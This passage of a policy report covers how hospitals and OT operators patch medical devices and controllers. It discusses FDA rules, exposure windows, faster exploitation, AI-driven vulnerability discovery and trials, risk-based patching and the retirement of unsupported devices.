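Hospitals also struggled to find out about fixes. One had about 400 suppliers and could not check all their websites every month. Elsewhere, a notice might go to the clinician who had bought the device, who did not know how to act on the notice. The nine organisations would track software versions, available updates and known flaws for office computers, but none did so for all its connected devices.

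The manufacturers preferred to deliver updates remotely, but few hospitals wanted this because they would lose control of the timing. In one case, a laptop that was part of a medical device started updating itself while in use. In another, a staff member accepted an update without knowing it would take hours, and the hospital had to cancel half a day of appointments.

Automatic updates suit some devices better than others. Medtronic's MyCareLink home monitor updates itself whenever it is plugged in and online. A failed update would interrupt monitoring but not treatment.

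Three months of validation, a wait of up to three months for the next package and six months of installation could add up to a year. These delays come from different organisations, so the total is only an illustration, but a fix can take that long even if nothing goes badly wrong.

The figures for OT are rougher. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) cites a survey of 150 respondents by the security company TXOne Networks, in which only 15% of organisations patched monthly or more often, and most sectors patched quarterly or less. At a plant that patches quarterly, a new fix would wait about six weeks on average, on top of any delay at the manufacturer. Nearly half of respondents cited a shortage of staff or expertise, and about as many were worried about downtime.

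### Does the FDA have to approve every security patch?

Manufacturers usually don't need new FDA approval for each security patch. In a fact sheet correcting common myths, the FDA tells them that it "does not typically need to review" changes made solely to strengthen cybersecurity.

FDA guidance from 2017 explains how to apply this to devices that go through the 510(k) process. The manufacturer first asks whether the change only strengthens security. If so, a new application is unlikely to be necessary, but the manufacturer must still test the change and record its reasoning. If testing reveals a side effect, the manufacturer must consider whether the change could create a serious new risk or alter how the device treats patients.

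Manufacturers can release a small patch without FDA review, but a new operating system might require an application because it could disrupt other software in the device. The FDA's 2026 guidance adds that changing how a device receives its updates may also require one. The FDA did approve the 2017 pacemaker update, and well-known cases like that may be one reason people still mistakenly believe that every patch needs approval.

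In guidance from 2016, the FDA also recommended deadlines for handling flaws that leave an unacceptable risk of patient harm. A manufacturer should warn customers within 30 days of learning about such a flaw and distribute a fix within 60. These are not strict legal deadlines, but a manufacturer that meets them can avoid a separate report to the FDA if it knows of no serious injuries or deaths linked to the flaw and belongs to a group that shares information about threats.

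In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer has no fix ready, so within 30 days it tells hospitals to disconnect the device from their networks. It distributes a patch by day 60, but hospitals may still need months to install it.

Hospitals can't avoid the wait by installing, say, Microsoft's patch themselves. In the European Union, according to Kustosch, they may install only updates that the device's manufacturer has validated. ECRI's *Software Patches for Medical Devices* (2020) gives hospitals similar advice, even for the ordinary computers that control medical equipment. If a supplier blames the FDA for a late patch, the hospital should ask how far the supplier has got with its own testing.

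### The exposure window

The exposure window runs from when a working exploit first exists until the device's operator installs the fix. In a hypothetical example, a researcher reports a flaw in an infusion pump on day 0, the manufacturer publicly discloses the flaw on day 30 and releases a validated fix on day 120, and the hospital installs the fix on day 210.

| Exploit exists | Fix installed | Exposure window |
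|---|---|---|
| Day 120 | Day 210 | 90 days |
| Day 32 | Day 210 | 178 days |
| Day 32 | Day 60 | 28 days |

If attackers need until day 120 to write an exploit, the pumps are exposed for 90 days. If AI helps them write one by day 32, the exposure almost doubles to 178 days, even though the manufacturer and the hospital have worked just as fast.

The manufacturer takes 88 of those 178 days to release the fix, and the hospital takes the other 90 to install it. A hospital that installed the fix on the day of release would still have been exposed for 88 days. Reaching the 28-day window would require the manufacturer to finish much earlier and the hospital to install the fix by day 60.

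Now suppose the hospital has 1,000 of these pumps and 300 can never take the fix. Those 300 stay exposed until the hospital retires them. If one pump exposed for one day counts as a pump-day, the slow schedule produces 224,500 pump-days by the end of the first year. Installing the fix by day 60 cuts this to 119,500, a reduction of just under half. The 300 unfixable pumps then account for more than 80% of the remaining exposure. The hospital can protect them only by replacing them or by using compensating controls, such as a separate network.

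### How fast do attackers exploit new flaws?

Several companies measure how quickly attackers exploit vulnerabilities, and their results differ widely. Mandiant, Google's security company, found that the average time between the release of a patch and the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 days for 2025, meaning that exploitation came a week before the patch on average.

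A few flaws that attackers exploited secretly for months before a patch existed could make the average negative, even if most exploitation came after patches were available. But when attackers find a flaw first, even an owner who installs every patch immediately is exposed for a while.

IAPS cites a larger drop, reported by the website Zero Day Clock, in the average time from disclosure to exploitation, from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The 2018 figure is more than ten times Mandiant's, so the two series must measure different things. The 2026 figure may also be too low. If the website groups flaws by year of disclosure, its 2026 average can include only flaws that attackers exploited within a few months, while its 2018 average includes flaws that attackers first exploited years later.

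The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed, high-severity flaws that attackers were confirmed to have exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. The median time between the disclosure of such a flaw and its appearance on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities fell from 8.5 days to 5, according to Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*. Attacks could begin even sooner, because CISA may add a flaw to the list after it is first exploited.

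All three sources show exploitation getting faster, but none covers medical devices or industrial controllers separately. Attackers have more reason to quickly exploit a flaw in a common firewall than one in a rare pump. It is unclear how much of the change is due to AI. Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to ordinary human and organisational failures, and does not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches. That judgement predates the much stronger models of 2026.

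### How many flaws is AI finding?

According to IAPS, an AI model first discovered a previously unknown vulnerability in 2024, and for most of 2025 people reported such discoveries in ones or tens. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 such vulnerabilities in open-source software. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

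Few of these products are medical or industrial, but pumps and controllers often contain the same operating systems and open-source components. After the Log4j flaw was discovered in 2021, hospitals in Kustosch's study had to ask manufacturers whether their devices were affected and when a fix would arrive. If similar flaws were discovered steadily, hospitals would have to ask those questions much more often.

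Manufacturers can fix more flaws without causing more interruptions on the ward if they bundle the fixes. A quarterly package with 50 fixes instead of five is still one update for the hospital to install, although the manufacturer has more testing to do. Emergency fixes are harder to absorb. The manufacturers in the study estimated that they issued a safety notice over a security flaw only once or twice a year across all their products. If AI made these notices monthly, a hospital with hundreds of suppliers could easily fall behind.

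### Do defenders get the best models first?

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public when it announced the model on 7 April 2026. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It committed $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

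IAPS found that the known participants were mainly IT companies and that the programme appeared to leave out major OT manufacturers such as Siemens, Rockwell Automation and Schneider Electric. The full list was not public, so it could have included one of them or a medical device maker. IAPS proposed a separate programme in which US national laboratories would work with AI companies and OT manufacturers.

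Access within government was also uneven. According to Sabin (2026) in *Future of Cybersecurity*, the NSA had Mythos Preview in late April, but CISA, which publishes most of the advisories on these devices, did not. OpenAI was offering governments a competing model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. It could also give approved defenders a more permissive model than the public one through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

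At a conference that month, Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant and now runs another security company, predicted "a near-term window where offense is uniquely advantaged". Such a window seems especially likely for pumps and controllers. An attacker can use a new flaw as soon as the exploit works, while a defender who finds the same flaw on the same day still has to get a fix validated and installed.

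Manufacturers have the source code that Claude lacked in Forescout's experiment, which is an important advantage. They could give a model the full code, the design documents and as many test units as it needed. They may not need the newest model either. AISI tried several models on its own systems, and all of them found something worth fixing (*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*). A manufacturer left out of Glasswing therefore has a weak excuse for not searching its own products.

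### What AI-assisted bug hunting found and missed

The most detailed public results come from two British government trials, neither of which covered medical devices or controllers.

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how teams from nine government organisations spent a month using AI to search their published code. They made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on model use, or about £32 per finding, not counting staff time. One flaw would have let an outsider run code on a government system by posting a specially written comment on a software project. The teams fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited one.

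Some of the 407 were already known and had other protections around them, so the total overstates how many new problems the models found. The models also flagged possible flaws much faster than people could check them. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre concluded that "finding isn't the same as fixing" and that organisations need careful triage, which means sorting the findings by importance.

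AISI had a similar experience when it searched a test copy of its research platform for vulnerabilities. One model combined five steps into an attack that let an ordinary user access other people's data. Finding the attack cost less than £150, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

When the models only read AISI's source code, they rated many harmless issues as serious. They overlooked protections elsewhere in the code and mistook deliberate design choices for errors. This method was the easiest to start, but it took the most human time because only the most experienced engineers could sort the real problems from the rest.

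This would be a bigger problem for a pump manufacturer. Its engineers would have to judge whether a flaw was real and how it might affect a patient, and the people qualified to do that may also be the ones who validate patches. If a manufacturer bought more AI searches without hiring more of these engineers, its patches could come out later.

### Patching everything or patching by risk?

The simplest policy is to install every update as soon as the manufacturer releases it. Then nobody has to guess which flaw attackers will use, and the software stays recent enough for the manufacturer to support.

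Keeping medical devices patched would be too expensive for many hospitals. One technician told Kustosch that the kind of update his IT colleagues could simply download might cost 10,000 euros for medical devices, and that his hospital had thousands of connected devices. Manufacturers do not charge for emergency fixes to flaws that threaten patients, but a device with an outdated operating system may need a paid upgrade before it can receive further security patches.

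Updates can also cause faults. Technicians had to reverse four of the 25 updates in the study, for reasons such as incompatible hardware or unexpected behaviour. Manufacturers often combine security fixes with new features, so an update might move a button that nurses rely on. A hospital that installed every update immediately would sometimes disrupt care to fix a flaw that no attacker would have used.

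The alternative is to patch the most dangerous flaws first. Rapid7 found that only 0.8% of newly disclosed flaws in 2025 had confirmed exploitation, up from less than 0.1% in 2022. CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities helps owners find them, and the FDA recommends that manufacturers include the list in their plans for handling flaws after sale.

A flaw reaches the list only after someone has exploited it, so the first victims get no warning. The list is still useful to a hospital that needs months to update its pumps, because a warning on day 5 leaves plenty of time to change the schedule. It is less reliable for rare devices with poor logs, because an attack on them might never be discovered.

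An owner also needs to know whether a listed flaw affects its equipment. With an SBOM for each device, software can compare every component and version with the list. A match shows that the vulnerable component is present, but not whether an attacker can reach it or a patient could be harmed. The manufacturers in Kustosch's study assessed those risks case by case. One explained that a flaw in an MRI scanner in a locked room poses a different risk from the same flaw in a portable ultrasound machine that anyone can pick up.

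Hospitals could do some of this themselves, but they would need the SBOMs and an accurate record of which software version each device runs. Only four organisations recorded versions, and all four typed them in by hand after each update.

### Does AI weaken the case for waiting?

Dragos argues that many OT flaws need no urgent patch. Whether AI weakens this argument depends on why the owner is waiting.

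Sometimes a patch would change very little. If a controller accepts commands from anyone on its network, an intruder on that network can already stop the pump it runs, and fixing a flaw in the controller's login page would not prevent that. This is true whether or not the intruder uses AI, and the owner's money would be better spent on keeping intruders off the network.

AI matters much more if an owner has postponed a patch because the flaw seemed too hard to exploit, since Irregular's results suggest that people are poor judges of what a model will find difficult. Claude still needed expert help with Forescout's PLC, but a controller may go years between updates, and models may no longer need that help by the next update.

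Owners may also wait to patch a device because attackers cannot reach it. That remains a good reason if the device's only connection is a data diode, but it is a weaker one if the device sits behind ordinary firewall rules.

AI also makes it riskier to judge flaws one at a time. Each of the five steps in AISI's example might have looked minor in a list sorted by severity, but together they gave access to other users' data. An owner who postpones dozens of minor patches could leave a similar path open.

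Dragos's argument therefore still applies to many individual controllers, but much less to the equipment that protects them. Kutscher reports that exploits were the most common way into the organisations Mandiant investigated in 2025, at 32% of intrusions, and that spies target devices such as routers and remote-access gateways. Restarting a gateway to patch it may cut off a contractor for ten minutes, but it doesn't stop a pump. Owners who can't patch everything quickly should start with gateways, firewalls and pump servers, then update the devices behind them during planned maintenance.

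NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* likewise advises organisations to rely on effective security controls as new flaws keep appearing, and to check that they can detect and contain an intruder.

### Retiring devices that nobody can fix

Postponed patches often never get installed. *Medical Device Defence* (Allani, 2026) describes hospitals that exempt a device from patching and never revisit the decision, and manufacturers that often do not reply when a hospital asks about a known flaw. Allani considers this normal, although it is one practitioner's account and not a survey.

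Eventually the manufacturer stops issuing fixes, and the hospital cannot make them itself. The FDA recommends that the manufacturer explain well in advance how responsibility for the risk will pass to the hospital, and warn that the risk will probably grow.

Hospitals replace MRI scanners and pumps when the equipment wears out or no longer meets clinical needs, and a manufacturer may end software support years before that. Negligence alone therefore doesn't explain why hospitals keep using unsupported devices, as Healthcare Innovation's *Healthcare Raises the Bar on Medical Device Security, But Vulnerabilities Remain* points out.

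Buyers can push for longer support before they sign a contract. In RunSafe's 2026 survey, 56% of organisations had rejected a device over security concerns, up from 46% in 2025, according to 24x7's *Hospitals Reject More Medical Devices, Cybersecurity Index Finds*. Such pressure should improve future equipment, but it doesn't protect the pumps already on the ward.

Allani proposes three rules for the United States:

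- Manufacturers would have to meet patch deadlines as a condition of selling a device.
- They would publish the end date for security support at the time of sale.
- Hospitals would need an inventory of their connected devices to receive payments from Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes.

The end date would be the easiest to introduce, and the EU will require one for industrial controllers from December 2027. Patch deadlines would help only if they allowed enough time for safety testing. The inventory rule would address a weakness, but hospitals with the fewest staff are the most likely to fail it. Cutting their payments would leave them even less money to replace old devices. A grant to build the inventory, followed by a deadline, would be safer.

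Water utilities face the same problem with smaller budgets. IAPS wants Congress to expand federal cybersecurity grants to state and local governments, with a focus on fixing known flaws. For a controller that can no longer receive fixes, the money would have to cover a replacement, the engineer who installs it and the cost of running the plant by hand in the meantime.

Even if the hospital with 300 unfixable pumps could afford 100 new ones a year, replacing them all would take three years. It should start with the pumps that deliver the most dangerous drugs and those it cannot take off the network. The rest could work offline until they were replaced.
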